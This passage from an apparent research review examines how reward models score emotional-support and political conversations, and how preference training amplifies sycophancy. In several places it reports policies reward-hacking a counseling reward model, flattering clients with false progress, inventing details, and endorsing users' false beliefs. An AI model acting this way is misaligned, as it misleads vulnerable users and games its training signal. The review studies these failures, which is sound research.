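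How much carries over depends heavily on the general data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the Skywork model that scored 57.9% started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was trained on 80,000 general pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on HelpSteer2 and got 81.7%. When they prompted the original Llama model to choose the better reply, it was right 80.1% of the time. The model apparently lost much of this ability during Skywork's training. It also became overconfident, with a calibration error of 33.1%, compared with 1.9% for the HelpSteer2 version. The training methods differed too, so the data may not explain all of the difference. But a developer who filters out emotional conversations could end up with either result, and RewardBench scores would be little help in detecting the worse one, since the Skywork model topped the leaderboard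 at release.

The largest limitation of the labels is that none of the seven principles covers whether the client's beliefs are justified. In the example of the silent friend, a warm correction and a warm endorsement could both receive full marks for empathy, relevance and clarity. The correction might score higher on self-exploration if it included a question about what else could explain the silence, so the principles probably give it a slight advantage. But no principle directly penalizes agreeing that the friend is a traitor.

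In one of the paper's examples, a client fears that relatives want to poison them but knows the fear is illogical. The trained policy and GPT-4o both acknowledge the distress and ask about other symptoms. The paper describes the trained policy's reply as better because it is more detailed and collaborative. A comparison like this can teach a reward model what good support sounds like, but not whether to endorse a false belief.

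### Long counseling dialogues

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) tests reward models on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which clients learn to examine the thoughts behind their distress. Work on what CBT calls automatic thoughts, such as "My friend has betrayed me," makes up 28.6% of the benchmark's prompts. The 118 cases, each six sessions long, come from textbooks, the American Psychological Association and a synthetic dataset. Each prompt contains summaries of the earlier sessions and the current one, followed by the most recent turns.

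The correct answer is always the counselor's reply in the original case. For the wrong answers, Zhou and colleagues prompted ten language models to write replies with a subtle flaw, drawn from 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported. Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

The best of 16 reward models and prompted language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, picked the counselor's reply in 86.5% of pairs. On the harder task of picking that reply out of five, which is closer to what a reward model does in training, it was right 67.0% of the time. Most of the others scored between 73% and 84% on pairs and between 45% and 67% on sets of five.

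Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came last in Luo and colleagues' comparison, also did poorly here, ranking 14th with 73.1% on pairs and 45.6% on sets of five. A model of the same size from the same series, but built on Qwen3, ranked fourth with 83.7% and 60.9%. The base model seems to make a real difference to how well a reward model handles these conversations.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of flaw. Averaged over six leading models, it was 85.8% on pairs where the therapist misbehaved, for instance by judging the client or not listening, and 79.4% on pairs where the reply risked making therapy harmful or useless, for instance by draining the client's motivation. On sets of five, the averages for the four groups of flaws lay between 65% and 68%. The paper is inconsistent about which group's accuracy falls most on the harder task, so the differences between groups deserve less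 weight than the overall drop. The individual flaws on which the models were least accurate include worsening problems and loss of hope, which a client may notice only weeks later.

A low score on this benchmark may reflect a preference for a certain style rather than poor judgment about therapy. Recent language models wrote all of the wrong replies, while most of the correct ones come from another source. A reward model that scores the polished style of such models higher would lose points for that alone. Zhou and colleagues excluded replies of very different lengths, but this does not remove differences in style.

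Missing knowledge seems to be part of the problem. When the team gave three prompted language models relevant CBT material to consult, all three became more accurate, and the weakest went from 65.1% to 69.5% on pairs. Showing them two worked examples made all three less accurate.

The benchmark barely tests for sycophancy because the therapist flaws it covers come from clients' complaints, which are about therapists who are distant, judgmental or incompetent. None of its 21 categories covers therapists who agree too readily, and a client whose therapist agrees that a friend is a traitor may not see this as a flaw. A reward model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still prefer a warm endorsement to a warm correction.

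### Rewards designed for empathy

Other teams have designed rewards specifically for emotional support and judged them by the policies they produce. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, argue that a reward based only on how empathetic a reply sounds produces templates, while one based only on the user's needs produces cold, practical answers. They had GPT-4o-mini give three scores between 0 and 1: for the policy's understanding of the user, for how well the reply expresses it, and for how the user would probably receive it. The reward is the harmonic mean of the three:

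r = 3 / (1/r_understanding + 1/r_expression + 1/r_reception)

The harmonic mean makes it hard for high scores to offset a low one. With scores of 1, 1 and 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.73 but the harmonic mean is 0.43. A separate penalty applies to replies that are repetitive, inaccurate or too flattering.

In the study, the policy started at 60.1 out of 100 on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence graded by a language model. Training on a general Skywork reward model raised the score to 62.3, and training on the new reward raised it to 66.6. The gain from the general model was about a third as large as the gain from the new reward, but its score was slightly higher than those from two earlier rewards designed for empathy (61.8 and 59.7). A reward model without special training on emotional support can evidently still improve a policy.

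Huang and colleagues report a much larger difference. On SentientBench, where a language model plays the person seeking support, a policy scored 91.4 when trained with their turn-by-turn scoring guides and 22.9 when trained with a conventional reward model that gives a single score. That reward model came from an earlier method, MICA, which scored 79.0 with its own training procedure, so the low score partly reflects a poor match between reward and procedure. The gain from the guides is also hard to reconcile with their 59.4% accuracy in predicting human choices. A difference between what simulated users and human annotators want could explain this, although 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology also preferred the new policy's replies, choosing them 51.5% of the time against about 24% for each of two rivals.

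*Echo-N1* trained one of the reward models for its empathetic companion model to tell human replies from machine replies. When this reward model was trained on replies alone, the policy learned to write lines that sounded human but did not fit what the user had said. *Echo-N1* reduced the problem by including the conversation and by swapping the last user message between dialogues, so that the reward model had to check whether the reply still made sense.

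A reward model trained on expert data about the right topic can still be unsafe to optimize against. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about 30,000 counseling examples labeled by clinical psychologists. It matched the psychologists' preferences in 78.5% of test cases. As a policy was trained on it, the reward kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate counseling test scored from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39.

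Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model with about 15,000 new pairs that targeted the bad habits the policy had learned. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed (78.6%), and the next policy learned mostly different bad habits. Using a language model to detect such habits during training, and subtracting a penalty for each, worked better and kept the MindEval score at 3.84 late in training. Filling a gap in the data therefore solves only part of the problem, because the policy will also exploit errors in a reward model that has plenty of relevant data.

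### Too cold or too agreeable

These studies found errors in both directions, with some responses too warm and others too cold. Giving advice too early is one way to be too cold. In one of Baldo and colleagues' examples, a client says that irritation "kinda took over" during a conflict at home. The policy trained on the reward model alone responds with a long recap and three techniques to try that morning, while the policy trained with penalties asks what happened when the irritation took over.

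*HEART* (2026) compared how people and prompted language models judged replies in emotional-support dialogues. The models agreed with people 78.7% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (79.5%). In ambiguous cases, agreement fell to 61.3%. When the models and people disagreed, the models tended to favor warm replies that did not engage with the details of the conversation. These were general language models, so a trained reward model may behave differently.

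Policies also drift toward stock phrases. *RLVER* (2025) found that policies trained without a reasoning step settled on safe reassurance such as "You're not alone". *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found in its first study that a single sequence of tactics, such as validating, paraphrasing and advising, fit 83% to 90% of language models' replies. In its second study, similar patterns fit 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6.4% of people's. Readers like such replies, so reader ratings will not discourage them. Users may like them less over a whole conversation, because those in *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) felt that an assistant that repeated similar responses did not understand them.

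Some errors are closer to flattery. The first habit that Baldo and colleagues penalized was telling clients that they had made progress or reached an important insight before they had said anything like that. The policy also made up details. When one client said that they had met their wife after her dental appointment and had ice cream, the policy asked what she had been like on "that first date". Both errors could make a client feel understood while replacing their account with a more pleasing one.

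These studies show that general reward models can usually distinguish good emotional support from bad, and that the models often reward generic warmth. None of the studies compares the rewards for agreeing and correcting replies, so it remains untested whether the models would score a warm endorsement above a warm correction. A suitable test would match the two replies for length and detail as well as warmth.

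### Emotional conversations in standard benchmarks

The benchmarks developers normally use would probably not reveal a problem with emotional conversations. Zhou and colleagues classify RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RMB as tests of general skills. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes RMB as covering helpfulness and harmlessness, and JudgeBench as focusing on factual and logical correctness. Neither description includes a category for emotional support.

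Some emotional prompts may still be mixed in, particularly in benchmarks that collect general chat, but a few would hardly affect the total score. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items, and most require the reward model to pick the best of four responses, so guessing on those would be right 25% of the time. If 2% of the items were emotional, a model whose accuracy on them fell from 80% to 25% would lose only 1.1 points overall.

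Newer benchmarks come closer to testing reward models on counseling and emotional support, but still don't test this directly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes a category for lifestyle and personal development, and no model it tested scored above 76% in any category. But it measures whether a reward model can identify what a particular user wants, and in the case of the silent friend, the user may want the endorsement.

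## Tests on political and moral questions that the training data did not contain

Deleting political and moral conversations from the training data did not make reward models neutral in the tests researchers have run. A developer might expect neutrality because the model would have no judgments from which to learn to score one side's opinions above the other's. Researchers have tested this expectation more directly for politics than for emotional support.

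### Reward models trained only on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They started from three Pythia base models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and used four datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to draw false answers from language models, FEVER contains claims about entities in Wikipedia, and SciQ contains science questions. The team used GPT-4 and Gemini to generate the fourth dataset, which contains 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods.

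A keyword search, followed by a manual check, found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. The team removed this content before training the reward models, then had each model score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning statement is that employers should decide.

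Left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of base model and dataset, whereas a neutral reward model would score them about equally. The difference usually grew with model size. Fulay and colleagues call the result unexpected because the training data were meant to be objective. The 12 combinations share three base models and one set of test statements, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent experiments would be.

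The direction also depended on the topic. For each topic, the table shows the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning statements, calculated by adding the topic's coefficient in the team's regression to the general one. It also includes three public reward models trained on standard preference data for comparison. The two columns may use different scales, so the sizes of the differences can be compared only within a column.

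| Topic | Trained on standard preference data | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The reward models trained on facts favored the left on labor unions and the right on the death penalty. A single left-right preference would not produce this pattern, so a developer who measured only the average across topics would miss leans in both directions.

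The differences in score are small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.23-point lead means the left-leaning statement about unions would win 56% of comparisons. But with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring statement by e^(0.23/0.1), or about ten.

### A check for word choice

The reward models' political lean could come from wording instead of politics. If false statements in the training data often contained "not" or "never", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could penalize both for those words. To check this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model on each dataset. It learned only which words and two- or three-word sequences were more common in true statements than in false ones. It had no pretraining, so any political lean it showed had to come from the dataset's wording.

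On the generated facts, the simple model leaned similarly to the reward models, so word choice may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relationship to the reward models' scores. Those datasets make up nine of the 12 combinations, and at least eight of the nine leaned left, so word choice probably does not explain most of the effect.

The check can't detect subtler differences between the two sides' statements. Some right-leaning statements are warnings, such as that a basic income discourages work, while their left-leaning counterparts describe benefits. A base model could represent hopeful sentences as more similar to true ones even if no single word causes the similarity. Some statements also make factual predictions, such as that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and differences in how a reward model trained on facts scores these might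 be legitimate.

The source of the lean therefore remains unknown. It may not come directly from the base model's opinions, because Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models leaned right before fine-tuning and left afterward. The base model may instead represent left-leaning statements as somewhat similar to true ones, so that training on facts raises the scores of both. Training the same models with the true and false labels shuffled would help separate these explanations, but the team does not report doing this.

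### Love and freedom

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that the base model matters. Their method, introduced a year earlier, has a reward model score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

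To test whether this pattern was general, the team studied ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and scored 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

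The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The effect was medium-sized, with group averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

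On average, both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. In answers about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the group that ranked the words higher in answers about the best thing also ranked them higher in answers about the worst thing. At least some of those scores therefore probably reflect familiarity with the words rather than approval of what they stand for.

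### Finding the difference in the base models

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models that the reward models were built from. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama again favored agency and Gemma communion, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so the difference existed before developers trained the models on preferences.

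They also measured the difference without choosing words in advance. The formula for the best possible policy can be turned around, so that the difference between two language models defines the reward that would turn one into the other. Up to a constant, this reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Used directly, the ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write. The team therefore weighted it by the average probability of the token:

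score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If Gemma answered "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 60%, the score would be 0.35 × 1.79, or 0.63. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a larger log ratio, 13.8, but its score is 0.000007.

"Freedom" had the highest score of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap tended to grow with the size of either model. A larger base model from the same family is therefore unlikely to remove the difference.

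### How much preference data it takes

The public reward models differ in their training as well as their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 Skywork preferences and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

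With the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and then stopped narrowing. The rankings of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed. Across the final models, the size of the gap depended mostly on the amount of data and little on its source, and removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

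That number does not apply to every base model. In a smaller follow-up, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from the other collection.

A large gap also remained between two public reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. This case is harder to interpret because the training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the base model's values too. Christian and colleagues say that separating the effect of the method from that of the base model would require more targeted experiments.

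The number of pairs is also a poor guide to how much data a developer would need on a particular topic. These were general preference datasets, and probably few of their pairs compared an answer that values independence with one that values relationships. A small set of pairs that make this comparison might have as much effect as a large general set, just as a few hundred corrected labels were enough to change how *WildReward* scored refusals.

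### Being honest about a bad cake

Tests with one-word answers have little in common with a conversation with someone who is hurt. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios that are a little closer. Someone has baked a cake or written a poem and asks for an opinion. The speaker privately rates it from one to five stars and must choose one of eight phrases (four descriptions and their negations). People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake often choose something indirect, such as "not amazing".

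From these choices, a model from cognitive science estimates how much weight the speaker gives to three goals:

U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

U_inf is high if the listener can work out the true rating, U_soc is high if the phrase suggests a good rating, and U_pre is high if the phrase makes the speaker seem to have the intended mix of honesty and kindness. The ω terms are the weights.

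Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two feedback datasets with two methods, DPO and proximal policy optimization, in all eight combinations. UltraFeedback consists of AI judgments that emphasize truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF consists of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Both models put more weight on informing the listener after training on UltraFeedback than after training on HH-RLHF, but Qwen put more weight on it than Llama with every dataset and method. Most of the change in the models' behavior happened in the first quarter of training.

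In one partial exception, all four combinations ended with a similar value under proximal policy optimization, about 0.7, for how much the speaker wanted to appear honest rather than kind. With DPO, Qwen's value approached 1 while Llama's stayed lower. All the runs with proximal policy optimization used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may have reduced the difference between the base models.

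These experiments tested policies, and none removed a topic from the feedback. They support the finding that preference training leaves part of the base model's values in place. They also show that a one-word answer reveals little about honesty. The Qwen-based reward model in Christian and colleagues' study favored words such as "love" and "family" more than the Llama-based one did, but Murthy and colleagues' larger Qwen policy gave more weight than Llama to informing the listener and generally less to pleasing them. A reward model that scores "Love" highly may therefore still favor telling the baker the truth.

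### What the remaining topics teach

The other source of opinions is the data that the developer keeps. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same language model on simulated ratings derived from opinion surveys. The simulated users were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. To measure what carried over to topics missing from the feedback, the team divided the questions into four domains, including economic policy and foreign policy, removed one domain before training, and tested both copies only on that domain.

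The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose different answers on 39.8% of questions from the missing domain with one prompt format and 33.7% with another. The copy trained mainly on ratings from Democrats also gave answers with more Democratic support in every run. Most of this partisan difference remained after a domain was removed. It was about two thirds as large as with all four domains included under one format, and more than four fifths as large under the other.

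The effect was weaker in larger models from other families. Mistral-7B carried over a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS-20B's differences varied with the domain and the prompt. The test sets were small, with only eight questions on foreign policy, and the models were policies trained with DPO, not explicit reward models. Still, this is the closest available comparison between removing a political topic and keeping it.

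Removing every political domain from the training data may not keep a model's political views from shifting. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers about a single subject. Training on 200 answers about economics moved the model's views in the same political direction on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance, with answers that leaned one way, had about three quarters of that effect. Even answers intended to be balanced moved the model to the right.

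One of their experiments is closer to sycophancy. The team rewrote accurate food safety advice in the tone of a wellness magazine. After training on 100 such answers, the model's score for pushing back against users who described dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user was distressed about a 5G tower, it offered sympathy, whereas the original model had firmly corrected the user's belief. None of the training answers was about delusions, so they would not obviously have triggered a filter for emotional conversations.

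These were assistants trained to imitate answers, not reward models trained on comparisons, and their training data were far narrower than an ordinary preference dataset. Mixing in an equal amount of general data cut the effect of the left-leaning economics answers by about half and the effect of the right-leaning ones by more. The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3. It would probably be weaker still with a large and varied preference dataset.

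Unrelated data can also change a model's political opinions without moving them left or right. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from the American South as its favorites and another to name teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become conservative and the second liberal. Both changed their answers to nine political questions, but in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction. They also became less coherent, so some of the change may have been noise. A developer therefore can't always use the apparent political leaning of the remaining data to predict how it will affect a model's answers on removed topics.

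### Disagreement about the size and direction of the lean

Tests using opinion surveys complicate the finding that reward models lean left. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven public reward models score the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups by agreement was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best matches were people from the South and people with less formal education, neither of which is an obviously left-leaning group.

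The method may explain part of the conflict with Fulay and colleagues' results. If a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers, the percentages are nearly even and best match the most divided groups. Groups with more extreme political views matched poorly, which is consistent with this explanation. Fulay and colleagues asked only which of two statements scored higher, which is closer to how a reward model affects a policy. Elle also found that describing a group in the prompt moved the scores only slightly closer to that group's opinions, so a developer probably can't correct an inherited lean with an instruction.

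In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six assistants leaned left on three standard tests, and all were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of 1,540 survey questions. But their answers shifted when the person asking stated a political identity. An assistant's lean on isolated statements may therefore differ from its lean in conversation, where users often reveal what they believe.

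The base model's influence may also be modest in some respects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favor text that a particular language model would be likely to write. This preference explained only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and between 4% and 16% for individual models. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues attributed about 27% of the differences between reward models' token rankings to the choice of base model. The two figures measure different things, and the larger one comes from questions chosen to reveal values, where the training data probably offered little guidance.

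### Whether filtering makes a reward model neutral

Filtering removes one source of bias, because raters can no longer teach the reward model directly which opinions to favor on the deleted topic. The argument that the model will be neutral on that topic also assumes that there are no other sources of bias. In the linear model, that would require starting weights that favor no side and remaining data unrelated to the topic. The evidence from real models is against both assumptions, since base models differ in their values before preference training begins, and training on one subject can change a model's opinions on another.

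Fulay and colleagues removed political content from all their datasets and did not train matching models with it left in, so their results can't show whether removal increased or reduced the models' left lean. The public reward models in their comparison were trained on ordinary preference data and also leaned left, but they differed in too many other ways to serve as a control. Most of the models in these studies are also small by current standards. The experiment still needed is to train two large reward models, one with political conversations and one without, and compare how they score replies that agree with a user and replies that correct the same user.

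A reward model with no left-right lean could still be sycophantic. It might score unfounded claims from conservative and liberal users equally, and in both cases score a reply that endorses the claim above one that corrects it. Similarly, a base model's preference for communion might favor advice to make up with a friend who has gone silent over advice to move on, but it would not determine whether the reply accepts that the friend has betrayed the user.

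For a developer who wants political balance, changing the data may work better than deleting it, because further training can shift a base model's lean. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), further training on political articles from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, reversed Qwen3-8B's left-leaning pattern, while training on matching Wikipedia articles preserved it.

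In a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each copy's partisan ratings with ratings drawn from the whole survey population. The share of questions on which the two copies disagreed fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. This made the copies more alike but not necessarily neutral, because both now learned the average opinion of the people surveyed. On a factual question where most people are wrong, a reward model trained this way would learn to favor the wrong answer.

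## What user and annotator ratings reward in these conversations

If a developer keeps people's ratings of emotional and opinionated conversations, the reward model will learn some sycophancy from them. How much it learns depends on who rates the responses and what the user has claimed. In most of the data researchers have examined, people prefer the more agreeable of two responses by a modest margin, but training can turn that into a large change in behavior.

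### A modest preference for agreement

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed which kinds of responses people favor in preference data. They described each pair of responses with 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the chance that a person will prefer a response if the other features stay the same. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. The regression also showed that people favored truthful responses.

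*PARROT* (2025), a later sycophancy benchmark, summarizes the effect of matching the user's beliefs as about a 6% higher chance that a response is chosen, estimated from roughly 15,000 comparisons. If that means a rise from 50% to 56%, the matching response scores 0.24 points higher under the Bradley-Terry model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader, a language model that separates warranted from unwarranted agreement, to three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between two models' answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four responses, and the team split these choices into pairs.

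Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset, and the table excludes them. Based on the team's figures, it shows how often raters chose the more agreeable response when the two differed. The last column covers pairs in which only one response agreed inappropriately.

| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable response | Chose the inappropriately agreeing response |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58.8% | 57.9% |
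| Chatbot Arena | 58.9% | 55.3% |
| Community Alignment | 52.5% | 50.4% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the common explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people, because much of the agreement that raters reward is warranted. But the figures in the last column are close to the 56% implied by the earlier study, except in Community Alignment, so the two studies differ more in how they interpret the preference than in the size they find.

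The grader's judgments of single responses are fairly noisy. It matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 test responses, but it flagged inappropriate agreement in 42.1% of responses, while another language model flagged it in 30.6%. The direction of the result is more secure, since a preference for agreement appeared in every dataset with all three graders the team tried.

When only one of two responses wrongly challenged a valid claim, Chatbot Arena users chose the other 74% of the time. Developers would want to keep these judgments in the training data, because a reward model trained without them could learn to correct people who are right.

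### How a small preference grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward model's scores makes a policy agree more often with false beliefs. Let A be 1 if a response endorses a false belief in the user's message and 0 if it corrects the belief. If training produces the best possible policy described earlier, the share of endorsing responses changes as follows:

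new share − old share = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

The covariance and the average, E, are taken over the starting policy's responses, and β is again the strength of the drift penalty. If endorsing responses are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones, the covariance is positive and training makes endorsement more common.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

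Here p is the share of the starting policy's responses that endorse the belief, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) for endorsing and correcting responses. In the invented example with the user ratings kept, p is 1/3, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1.54 and E is 3.49. The warm endorsement's share of responses rises by 0.222 × 5.85 / 3.49, or 37 percentage points, from 33.3% to 70.5%.

The result also depends on the starting policy. If that policy had endorsed the user's belief only 1% of the time, the same scores would have raised the share to 4.6%. Keeping biased ratings is therefore less risky for a developer whose policy already corrects people kindly, although repeated rounds of training could compound the increase.

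With a strong drift penalty, only the reward gap determines whether endorsements become more or less common, but with a weak one, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of endorsements score 0 and 10% score 3. The endorsements average 0.3, so the reward gap is −0.2, and training with β = 10 makes them slightly rarer. With β = 1 they become more common because the policy shifts toward the few that score 3, and a developer who measured only the average gap would miss this.

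Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap to the labels. In their idealized model, the reward can take any value for any response, and the developer fits it to unlimited data. Comparing two endorsements or two corrections then affects only the rankings within that group. Only mixed pairs, which compare an endorsement with a correction, can raise or lower the rewards of endorsements as a group relative to corrections.

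For each mixed pair, let P be the share of raters who prefer the endorsement. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward gap is positive exactly when the average of

ln(P / (1 − P))

over the mixed pairs is positive. The average can be negative even if endorsements win most comparisons. If raters prefer the endorsement by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 95% to 5% in the tenth, the average is −0.11. A few errors that nearly everyone recognizes can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery.

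If the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly, a positive gap is guaranteed only when the average exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, this threshold is 0.22, equivalent to raters choosing the endorsement 55.5% of the time. The measured preferences for inappropriate agreement are about that size, so under the theory a positive gap is likely in such data but not guaranteed.

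This narrows down which ratings a developer worried about sycophancy needs to examine. In this model, two sympathetic replies that both agree the silent friend is a traitor can't create a reward gap, so deleting the pair doesn't protect against sycophancy. In a real reward model, a preference for the warmer of two endorsements could still affect how the model compares an endorsement with a correction.

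Balancing the opinions in a dataset would not prevent the problem either, because raters can favor responses that agree with the user, whichever side the user takes.

### Scores for endorsing and correcting answers

Shapira and colleagues measured the difference in the scores that public reward models give to responses that endorse a mistake and responses that correct it. They used factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user objected to the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the team generated and scored 64 responses of each kind.

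The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across reward model designs and slightly higher when the user objected than when they made a hesitant suggestion.

The team then tested whether the gap predicts behavior under best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. With N = 16, a response at the 90th percentile of scores is 3.3 times as likely as it would be without selection, while a median response is almost never chosen. As N grew, the selected answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. The gaps predicted this even though the team had measured them on a different model's responses.

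Corrections scored higher than endorsements of mistakes on most prompts, and optimizing against the reward model made the policy more accurate on those prompts. Deleting every comparison between an endorsement and a correction could remove that benefit along with the harm. But the overall effect depends on the size of the score gaps as well as how often corrections score higher. In the one case the team reports, a policy trained with proximal policy optimization endorsed more mistakes across all prompts than the version without that training.

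All of these questions have known answers, which a reward model may recognize from its base model's knowledge. It cannot use that knowledge to determine whether a particular friend has been disloyal. The reward gap could therefore be larger in emotional conversations, and the 30% to 40% figure is not a good estimate for them.

### Ratings of advice about personal conflicts

Experiments with people give more direct evidence about users who are hurt or angry. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behavior.

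In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model was instructed to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

Participants rated the quality of endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the endorsing assistant more and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again. But the endorsing replies made them worse judges of their own conduct. In the live conversations, they were 25% more convinced that they had been right than participants in the disapproving condition, and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

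Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings are more like a thumbs up or down than a choice between two responses. They can be roughly converted to the same scale as the preference data. In the live conversations, quality ratings differed by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, and the reported uncertainty implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random participant from the endorsing condition would give a higher rating than one from the disapproving condition about 59% of the time.

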